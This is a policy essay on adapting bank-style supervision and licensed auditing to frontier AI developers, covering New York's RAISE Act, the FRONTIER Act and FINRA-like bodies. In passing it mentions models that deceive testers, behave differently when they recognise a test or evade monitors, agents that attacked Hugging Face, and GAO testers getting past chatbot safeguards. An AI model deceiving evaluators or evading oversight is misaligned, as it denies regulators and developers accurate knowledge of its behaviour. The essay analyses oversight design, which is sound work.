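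Wills would use supervision sparingly, because officials with so much discretion can act arbitrarily. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article his essay summarises, he would reserve it for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim justifies the risks of discretion, and supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI is such a case because the industry has few firms, the stakes are high, the technology changes fast, and the companies know more than the state.

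### Four features of the industry

Regulators can afford a permanent team for every company only while there are few companies. The New York Fed's teams of about 20 covered twelve firms, and Wills would start with the developers of the most capable models. But this group may not stay small. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in three years. A company could then build an equally dangerous model and stay far below a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

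*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes ways to control the pace of frontier AI, argues that the comparison with bank supervision fails across borders, because a laboratory ordered to stop work worth years of effort might take that work to another country. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with developers, and that smaller developers have lighter duties. Such conditions could restrain a company that needs American customers and computing power, but they would do little about a foreign open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

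Wills concedes that many of frontier AI's risks, especially the most serious, are still speculative, whereas bank failures are familiar and economists can estimate their cost. A critic could object that supervision is sure to have drawbacks, such as delayed products, while the disasters it is meant to prevent may never happen. Wills answers that officials can gather information first and hold off on rigid rules until they know more.

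That is a good defence of the power to demand evidence, which takes some of a developer's staff time, but a weaker defence of the power to stop a release, which could cost the developer a large share of its income. However, officials who wait for a disaster before acquiring the power to stop a release will have it too late. Authorities can sell a failed bank and repay its depositors, but nobody can recall model weights that criminals have copied. Officials should therefore have both powers from the start, and should need much stronger grounds to stop a release than to demand evidence.

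The speed of change also favours supervision over detailed legislation. New York's legislature passed its law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December and an amended version the following March, and the law takes effect in January 2027. In the 18 months between the legislature's vote and that date, a supervisor could change its questions to developers many times.

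Bank supervision, though, can be slow. The largest firms under the New York Fed took an average of 1.4 years to resolve a matter requiring attention. If a developer released a model every three months and fixed faults at that pace, it would release five more models before fixing a fault in the first. Much of the delay comes from procedures that a new regulator wouldn't have to copy. For example, a supervisor could impose a temporary limit on a model within days and negotiate the permanent remedy afterwards. The developer would need a quick way to appeal, because a limit based on a mistaken test could quickly do harm.

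The last feature is that companies know more than officials do. Wills observes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where the same is true. Supervisors who can read internal documents and question staff learn what a company has not announced, including new capabilities and how it uses its own models.

Questioning a company's staff works well when somebody there knows the answer. If a bank's valuations are out of date, a manager can usually explain why. But a developer's engineers may not know why their model deceives testers. An official can still discover that they do not know, which matters if the company has claimed otherwise. An official who sees several developers can also compare them. If three developers have people check a sample of the work their monitors passed, and a fourth does not, the official does not need to know more about AI than the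 developers to ask the fourth to start.

Even so, someone has to recognise which developer has the better method, and governments pay people who can do this less than the companies do. Wills thinks governments can attract some of them by offering public service and the authority to make important decisions. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes instead that an industry-funded body pay market wages.

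### No agreed measure of risk

A more basic objection is that finance has agreed measures of risk and AI does not. Suppose banks must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted loans. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted loans and $7 billion of capital is $1 billion short. Its managers may dispute how risky a loan is, but they and the examiners agree on the calculation and on what happens if the bank falls short. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon. A critic could conclude that AI supervisors would have no standard to enforce.

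Wills's supporters conclude the opposite, that fixed rules are worse than discretion when there are no good measures. Suppose a law allowed a model to give usable answers to at most 2 per cent of a set of chemistry questions. The developer in the earlier example would pass with six usable answers out of 400, even though better elicitation raised the count to 90. An official enforcing the rule might have to accept the first result, but a supervisor with discretion could insist on the stronger test.

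This reply shows why a fixed number would be a bad rule, but not that officials would use their discretion well. Somebody still has to decide whether 90 usable answers are too many, and two competent officials could reach opposite decisions about the same model. The company would have grounds to call that arbitrary. Wills himself lists arbitrary decisions and uncertainty about how to comply among the drawbacks of supervision. Fear of a legal challenge could also make officials hesitate. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners felt pressure to gather more evidence even though they had agreed measures to cite.

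Officials could reduce the problem by settling the procedure before anyone runs the test. The supervisor would state which tools the model may use, who will grade the answers, and what result would delay the release. An accountable official would have to choose that threshold, give reasons for it, and revise it as the evidence improves, but could do so without scientists agreeing on how dangerous the model is. The developer would know what to expect, and the official would find it harder to relax the standard after seeing a disappointing result.

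An agreed measure can still be a poor one. Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet followed the accounting rules but left out large losses. Even so, bank examiners had a recognised number to question, whereas an AI supervisor would often have to establish what to measure first.

### What a bank examiner could do at an AI company

Suppose an experienced bank examiner with no training in AI joins the team checking the nerve-agent claim. The examiner notices that managers approved the release seven hours before the chemistry results arrived. Seeing this problem takes no knowledge of language models, and the examiner knows from banking whom to interview about it. But the examiner would need training to realise that ten attempts at each question may be too few. Even after a short course, the examiner could not judge a claim by the developer that its testers drew out everything the model could do.

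The table compares the two kinds of expertise for each of an audit's main tasks.

| Task | What financial examiners already do | What a frontier developer adds | Does the skill transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining governance | Check who approved a decision and whether risk staff could stop it | Release decisions and safety frameworks | Transfers |
| Tracing records | Follow a sample of loans to contracts and valuations | Checkpoints, test logs and training records | Transfers with training |
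| Interviewing staff | Ask several people the same question and compare their answers | Engineers' technical explanations | Transfers, with an engineer present for technical questions |
| Validating a model | Review its design, data and results, and the validators' independence | Countless uses and possible evaluation awareness | Review of the process transfers with training; many of the tests are missing |
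| Testing dangerous capabilities | Nothing comparable | Elicitation, weapons science and hacking | Missing |
| Judging safeguards | Test controls against error and fraud | Refusals, filters and monitors that people or models may evade | Transfers with training |
| Investigating an incident | Reconstruct events from records and interviews | Huge numbers of machine-written messages, and causes that lie in training | Reconstruction transfers with training; tracing the cause to training is missing |

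People can easily overestimate how much of model validation transfers, because it sounds like the closest match. A bank can check a credit-scoring model against whether each borrower repaid, which it knows within a year, but a language model has no single outcome to check against. A language model may also act differently when it recognises a test, whereas a credit model gives an applicant the same score whether a validator or a loan officer runs it.

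Validators would still bring useful habits, such as looking for gaps in the data, comparing a model with simpler alternatives, and expecting to have enough authority to delay its use. But few supervisors have this background. In 2014, only about one in ten of the New York Fed's risk specialists worked on models. Examiners may also get little practice with generative AI, because the American guidance on models leaves it out.

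Financial supervisors have more relevant experience with safeguards. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a checklist fails against a system that can read it and plan around it. Fraudsters and bank managers can do the same, and supervisors have long dealt with both. An examiner who remembers how Silicon Valley Bank changed a model's assumption to reduce its measured risk would be quick to ask why a developer had changed a monitor just before an audit. The new difficulty is that the model itself may evade the check, perhaps without anyone in the company intending it, and supervisors would need engineers to detect this.

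One of the most useful checks in the Hugging Face investigation was tracing a random sample of messages to the agents that sent them. This is an ordinary audit technique, which a bank examiner could have designed and would probably have required from the start. But even with a complete set of messages, investigators could not have determined from the messages alone what in the models' training had produced the behaviour.

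A team could therefore assign its examiners to governance, records and interviews, and its engineers and scientists to tests of the model. The two groups should work together on safeguards and incidents, because each would notice things the other missed. This division of work would reduce the number of scarce engineers and scientists a regulator needed, but a financial regulator would still need some, since the tasks with no counterpart in finance are the ones that show whether a model is dangerous.

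### How financial authorities use AI themselves

Financial authorities are still learning to use AI in their own work. In April 2026 a University of Cambridge survey with 628 respondents found that two in ten regulators were at an advanced stage of adoption. The Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world, surveyed 42 authorities in 2025. Each authority makes up more than 2 per cent of that sample, so a few different answers could noticeably change the results.

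How much an authority uses AI is also a poor measure of how well it can audit AI. Staff who use a language model to summarise bank reports will learn that it sometimes invents figures, but not how to search its training records or draw out a dangerous ability. An authority could forbid its staff to use chatbots and still employ excellent testers.

The same distinction applies to experience regulating AI in finance. The acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) described the department's record as making rules for financial companies' responsible use of AI in the governor's announcement of the RAISE Act (reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). That experience would be valuable for examining the bank's customer-service assistant, but much less valuable for examining the model behind it.

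### New York's new office

New York will soon test how well a financial regulator can oversee frontier AI. Its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies, will also implement the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from 1 January 2027. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, the office responsible, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will be part of DFS and report to its superintendent.

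New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, if a company develops, deploys or operates them in New York. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these developers must register, publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

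Companies are legally required to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a safety promise in one is against the law. If the developer of the nerve-agent model released it before the tests it had promised, an official could cite the company's own framework. But the company writes that framework and can avoid some breaches by promising less. It must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see it weaken a promise.

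Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Mondaq explains that "catastrophic" means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a chemical weapon. These summaries cover a period that an audit tied to release would miss, but they may arrive late, because the department's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. If engineers start using a model on 2 January, the first summary might not arrive until 30 April, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged their messages in five days.

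Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would be a practical use of financial expertise, because regulators could handle the reports securely and set clear rules about who may read what without knowledge of language models. Sharing reports this way would also create another target for hackers, a risk Wills raises about supervisors' access to company secrets.

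DIGIT can make rules, which may let it ask for more detailed filings. But the duties that National Law Review lists are to publish, register, file and report. They do not include letting officials question engineers, work inside the company or test an unreleased model. New York will therefore have a much better-informed regulator than before, but the regulator will lack the access that makes bank supervision effective.

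New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state can also charge $1,000 a day for certain filing failures, or $365,000 for a full year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the European Union's maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million. New York's fines might embarrass a large developer but would hardly affect its finances.

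Enforcement in court depends on a second agency, the Attorney General's office. On 17 November 2026 the Attorney General announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will lead her office's enforcement of the act and give technical help to other investigations. Her office also encourages employees of AI companies to report dangers, which could supply evidence that a company has left out of its filings. Unlike California's law, the act adds no protection for these employees, probably because existing New York law may already cover them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

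In September 2026, the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that he will oversee the introduction of the act. His background suits an office that must register companies and check their filings. Department staff with experience of technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already helping, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more full-time staff would follow. The important question is how many of them will be able to judge a capability test.

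The registration portal has since opened, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must use it by 1 January. The governor launched a university centre at the same time, which could provide some of the missing technical skill. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, the state's $500 million public-private partnership.

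The number of scientists is impressive, but it does not show how much time they will give. If each spent a tenth of a working week on the centre, together they would equal eight full-time people. They will also divide that time among many subjects. One of the centre's chairs, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, told CBS News in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* that it could work on preventing agents from escaping their test environments and on understanding new kinds of attack. Both are valuable research, but DIGIT could not use either to judge whether a particular company's framework is adequate this month.

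Access is a bigger limitation. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists could repeat published tests and attack released products, but could not examine a model that a company uses only internally. DIGIT will receive confidential summaries about those models and may pass them to other government authorities, but neither its officials nor the centre's scientists could test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

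### What $10.4 million would buy

New York has set aside $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The money will pay for computer systems and a team whose final size the state had not announced. The federal testing centre received slightly less in fiscal 2026, $10 million, and FedScoop says that amount had not changed for three years.

If five large developers register and each needs a team of 15 to 20 people, as a very large bank does, the state would need 75 to 100 people. Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025) reports that DFS has a staff of 1,359 and a budget of $345 million, or about $254,000 per employee including offices, systems and other overheads. An experienced AI engineer might cost $400,000, as in the earlier calculation for the federal centre. The table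 compares these costs with that of a mixed team, which falls between them.

| Team | Cost per person | 75 people | 100 people | People $10.4 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFS average | $254,000 | $19.1 million | $25.4 million | 41 |
| Half at the DFS average, half engineers | $327,000 | $24.5 million | $32.7 million | 32 |
| All engineers | $400,000 | $30 million | $40 million | 26 |

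Even the cheapest full set of teams would cost almost twice the reported budget, and the most expensive nearly four times. These figures exclude the cost of computing power for tests. Investigating one incident a year at each developer would add $2 million if each investigation used as many AI credits as the one into the Hugging Face attack. Spending on registration systems would reduce the staff further. If these systems took a third of the budget, the rest would cover about 27 people at the department's average cost, or five for each developer.

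The comparison is rough. A large bank has many more businesses to examine than an AI developer, so 20 people may be too many. But bank supervisors can rely on established accounting rules and external auditors, while an AI team would have to do more of the testing itself. Some department staff may also work on the act without using its budget, and more than five companies could meet the act's thresholds.

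DFS usually spreads its staff far more thinly, with 1,359 people for more than 3,000 financial institutions, or fewer than one person for every two institutions. DIGIT's budget is reasonable for receiving reports, checking them for gaps and following up on the worst ones, but it could not pay for the continuous supervision that Wills recommends.

Developers must pay assessments, as banks often do to fund their supervisors, so money need not be the obstacle. If five developers split a cost of $25 million equally, each would pay $5 million, which is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the act's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest. Hiring would be harder, because the state would compete with the companies, METR and the federal government for the same engineers.

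The act may also change before DIGIT has built its team. The federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models. The proposal could also limit the computing power companies use, and would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027. With licensed auditors, New York would need fewer testers of its own, but before licensing anyone it would have to hire people who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

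## Public inspectors, licensed auditors or an industry body

In 2026, Americans were debating four arrangements for auditing large language models. Officials could test the models themselves, or leave the work to licensed private auditors or to an industry-funded body under public oversight. Developers could also commission audits voluntarily, as six companies have promised the White House they will.

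### A public agency that tests models itself

A developer that dislikes a public agency's findings cannot switch to a more lenient agency, so the agency does not risk losing business by reporting problems. Officials who examine every developer can also compare them. They can work with classified material and, if the law allows, order a company to fix the problems they find. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the newsletter Amuse on X.

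The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, showed in spring 2026 what a public body can learn by secretly testing released products. Its investigators tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, using a scenario involving an explosive device for two of them and an attack on the electrical grid for the other two. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that safeguards on all four responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts. The investigators still obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make plans that the GAO judged largely viable.

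Anthropic said that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms, and the GAO agreed. The tests therefore show that a determined person can get past the safeguards, but they do not establish how often this happens or how much the models added to what the investigators already knew.

The GAO released its report in November, five months after the administration stopped the federal testing centre from publishing. Because the GAO belongs to Congress, the White House has less control over it. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Making a testing agency formally independent would therefore give it little protection. Congress could still require by law that any new director carry out certain duties, such as publishing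 results. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish the testing centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Pay is a harder problem. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so the centre's entire $10 million appropriation would pay for about ten. They could run the most sensitive tests and check a sample of other people's work, but somebody else would have to do most of the testing.

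### Private auditors licensed by the state

Supporters of licensing want private firms to audit models. These firms could pay market wages, grow with demand and compete to develop better tests, while officials decide what counts as safe and which firms are fit to check. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, argues that such independent verification organizations (IVOs) would keep the facts about a model separate from political choices. Scholl criticises this idea in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* and traces a similar one to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, now of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

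Two states have passed laws on AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would create two kinds of audit.

| Law or bill | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor judges | Who may do it | Main rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest must, every year from 2028 | Whether the company followed its safety plan | Anyone with demonstrated competence | No shared financial interest |
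| California AB 1405 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | From 2029, registered auditors only | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own earlier work |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of AI systems and models | Organisations that prove their expertise to the state | Annual report on relevant funding |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large developers must, every year | Whether the company followed its safety framework | Anyone with demonstrated competence | No shared financial interest; no payment that depends on the result |
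| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers must, at least every six months | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Licensed IVOs | Proof of independence from the AI industry before licensing |

Illinois was the first state to make such audits compulsory, starting in 2027 by some accounts. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but needs no licence. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that offers AI assurance, argue in the Korea Times that the law requires a profession that does not yet exist. Accounting firms can check a company against its written controls but are new to frontier models. Evaluation laboratories, which know the models, do not certify compliance.

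The Malackowskis add that many laboratories have research relationships with developers, and claim that the law forbids such relationships. But the rule they describe covers only financial interests, so a laboratory that takes no money from a developer might qualify. The bigger limitation is that the Illinois auditor checks only whether a company kept its own promises, however weak.

California regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405 an auditor registers by listing its services, procedures and certifications, according to Mondaq, and must keep its reports for ten years. It cannot assign staff to audit anything they were responsible for at the same company within the previous 12 months. Registration will not show whether an auditor is competent. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risks. Developers have some reason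 to hire these auditors, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Nine days later he issued an executive order that brought several deadlines forward, so the state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. He also appointed four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger rules. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, and officials could halt a model immediately in an emergency,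 subject to court review (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

None of this is law yet. Newsom's staff have drafted legislation that he wants passed before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes over in January.

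The federal bill goes further than either state's law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Such a developer's IVO would examine its internal use of models as well as its public products. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license IVOs after reviewing their methods and staff qualifications.

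The IVO would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. No test can settle this, because an auditor who found that the nerve-agent model gives usable help once in 10,000 attempts would still have to weigh that against the model's value to medicine or business. Freedman wants auditors to supply facts and officials to make political choices, but under this definition auditors would make part of the political choice. The under secretary could return that part to officials by setting limits for particular dangers.

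If the IVO finds that the developer needs a stronger filter, the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. If the IVO believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model, including its use inside the company.

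The bill is weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a deadline. But the section on IVOs appears to set no penalty for a developer that replies on time but leaves the filter unchanged. The under secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

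Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

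### The credit rating agencies

Before 2008, American banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl, if one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient one. The agencies gave top grades to securities that later collapsed. Scholl predicts that AI auditors would likewise do the minimum government requires and compete on speed and cost. Some parts of his argument apply to AI auditing better than others.

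The banks chose and paid the rating agencies, and developers would choose and pay their auditors under the FRONTIER Act. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, including Freedman and Miles Brundage, rules out payment that depends on results for all work by embedded evaluators. These bans would not solve the problem, because an auditor could still lose the next contract by reporting a bad result, just as rating agencies knew they might if they gave a low rating.

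Evaluators who work for free still face pressure because they need developers to give them access. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Scholl's comparison therefore applies to nonprofits too. The signatories of the Forum's letter come closer to a solution by asking for protection from retaliation and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

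Scholl also argues that the agencies had little to fear from a wrong rating, since any penalty would come years later and would not threaten their survival. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. That report would then cost the auditor an average of $1.5 million in the next year's fees. If a lenient report had a one in 100 chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh that loss, far more than the $745,000 fine paid by the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange.

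The FRONTIER Act would make lawsuits even less of a threat by protecting a licensed IVO from being sued when a catastrophe occurs, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without such protection, few firms would audit a frontier developer, because one mistake could make them liable for a disaster. But the bill also requires the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but only if officials are willing to close an auditor. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left, and at first there may be even fewer IVOs.

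Government approval did not make the rating agencies reliable, and Scholl expects licensing to do no better with IVOs. The comparison is weaker here because officials would have more power over IVOs. American regulators gained clear powers to supervise the rating agencies only in 2006, and Congress barred them from regulating the methods behind the ratings. The FRONTIER Act would let officials reject an IVO's methods, revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete, and order a new assessment to check its findings. Whether licensing works therefore depends on whether officials have the skill to use these powers.

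Customers will not necessarily demand strict audits. Investors risked their own money on badly rated securities, but the victims of a nerve agent may never have bought anything from the developer. Scholl says some buyers might see a light audit as a sign that the company focuses on features. He seems right, so the auditor's full findings should go to officials as well as customers.

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would help readers recognize audits that are cheap because they are shallow, by showing that one auditor had only queried the model while another had also read the training records. In its letter, the Forum asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, which would also make a shallow audit harder to excuse. Neither measure would expose an auditor who saw everything and reached a lenient conclusion.

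Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing their own. Scholl objects that it would also remove auditors' reason to compete, but officials could preserve that incentive by giving more work to auditors who perform better. For example, they could test each auditor on a model with ten planted faults and assign more developers to one that finds eight than to one that finds four. Auditors would then compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. California's report recommends that the state consider assigning audits itself, according to CalMatters.

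Scholl makes a strong case against letting developers choose their own auditors, but goes too far in saying that a market for auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A pool stops a developer from withholding an auditor's fee, but a regulator also needs the state to assign auditors. Otherwise the developer could still hire somebody else, and would favour the most lenient auditor paid from the pool.

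Licensing could also create a shortage of auditors. Amuse on X warns that if only a few firms qualify and each takes months to schedule, the delay could do as much harm as a ban. The newsletter wants officials to publish waiting times and consider letting developers take valid evidence from one auditor to another. Reusing evidence would save repeated work but make it easier to leave a strict auditor, so developers should have to tell the regulator why they switched auditors, as American listed companies do when they replace their accountants.

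### Who may publish the findings

Even if nobody can dismiss an auditor, the audit can have little effect if the company controls the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer, not the auditor, publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The developer must justify each type of redaction, and officials can ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. The IVO sends its complete report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so officials do not depend on the published version.

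The rules for annual compliance audits are less clear. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted version of any report it redacts for publication. A developer could exploit this inconsistency, so the new draft should state that officials receive the full, unredacted report.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, with redactions subject to a time limit and allowed only for a few reasons, such as privacy and public safety. It also calls for evaluators to have direct access to the company's board. This would help when managers dispute a finding, but if the board agrees with the managers, only an outsider with the full report can do anything more.

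### An auditor of auditors

Some proposals for private auditing would also create an "auditor of auditors", a body that checks the quality of audits, much as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would do part of this job by licensing IVOs and ordering repeat assessments.

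Such a body would start with the auditor's working papers. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave six dangerous answers to 400 chemistry questions. The inspectors' own chemists grade a random 60 of the 394 answers the auditor marked as harmless and find three dangerous ones. At that rate, the auditor missed about 20. The sample is too small to give a reliable total, but it is enough to justify grading all the answers again.

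Inspectors cannot tell from grading whether a test was too easy. To find out, they would repeat part of it with better tools or more attempts, and compare how several auditors tested the same danger.

Regular inspection would also change the auditor's incentives. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be $150 million because a lenient report had only a one in 100 chance of being penalised. If inspectors rechecked one audit in five and always recognised a lenient one, a $7.5 million penalty would be enough. If they recognised only half of the lenient audits they rechecked, the penalty would have to be $15 million. The inspectors' skill therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, and an inspecting body without its own engineers and chemists would do little to deter lenient audits.

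Inspection also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Auditors might likewise fill their files with whatever the inspectors count. They would find it harder to prepare for a few tests repeated without warning than for a review of paperwork.

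### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, who must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. A broker who loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

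Thomas proposed an equivalent for AI in April 2026. He argues that such a body could pay engineers what they are worth and write rules faster than an agency, with help from people who know the technology. The president would also be unable to remove its board members. Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Google adopted the idea in June under the name "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published his own version and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. These versions share a model but differ in important details:

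- **Supervisor.** The reported Treasury plan would have the body report to the SEC. Thomas prefers a new supervisor built from the federal testing centre, because the SEC has experience with such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to test for biological or cyber threats.
- **Testing.** Under Google's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Thomas would make membership compulsory by law and have staff audit a model's whole life, including its use inside the company.
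- **Board.** Hassabis envisages winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Thomas would rather have people with good judgement and experience of adversarial oversight, and wants independent governors to outnumber industry's by two or three.
- **Foreign models.** Google and Hassabis would apply the rules to them. Thomas agrees but would give foreign companies no vote, and he would leave open-weight models to the supervisor.

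Thomas observes that the other proposals leave out who would check compliance and what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. In his version, staff would try to settle disputes and could order extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines, and could write a rule itself if it asked the body for one and the response was inadequate.

One objection to an industry body is that developers would control their own regulator. Thomas replies that each developer wants its rivals scrutinised, so at least one will usually favour enforcing any given rule. This is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than the others, but less so when it would delay them all, because every member would then gain from weakening it. The leading AI developers could also agree among themselves more easily than FINRA's thousands of member firms, because there are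 so few of them.

Independent governors offer some protection, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the governors' interests can drift over time. The researchers want no industry money to fund the writing of safety standards. Under their proposal, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, while research institutions and nonprofits with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Multi-year agreements would tie each company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

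Thomas would raise money by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the charge on to their customers. A charge of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million, enough for 100 engineers at his estimate of $1 million each. Since the law would set the limits of the charge, no developer could cut off the money after a bad report. This protects evaluators from financial pressure better than private contracts do, but industry would still have seats on the board.

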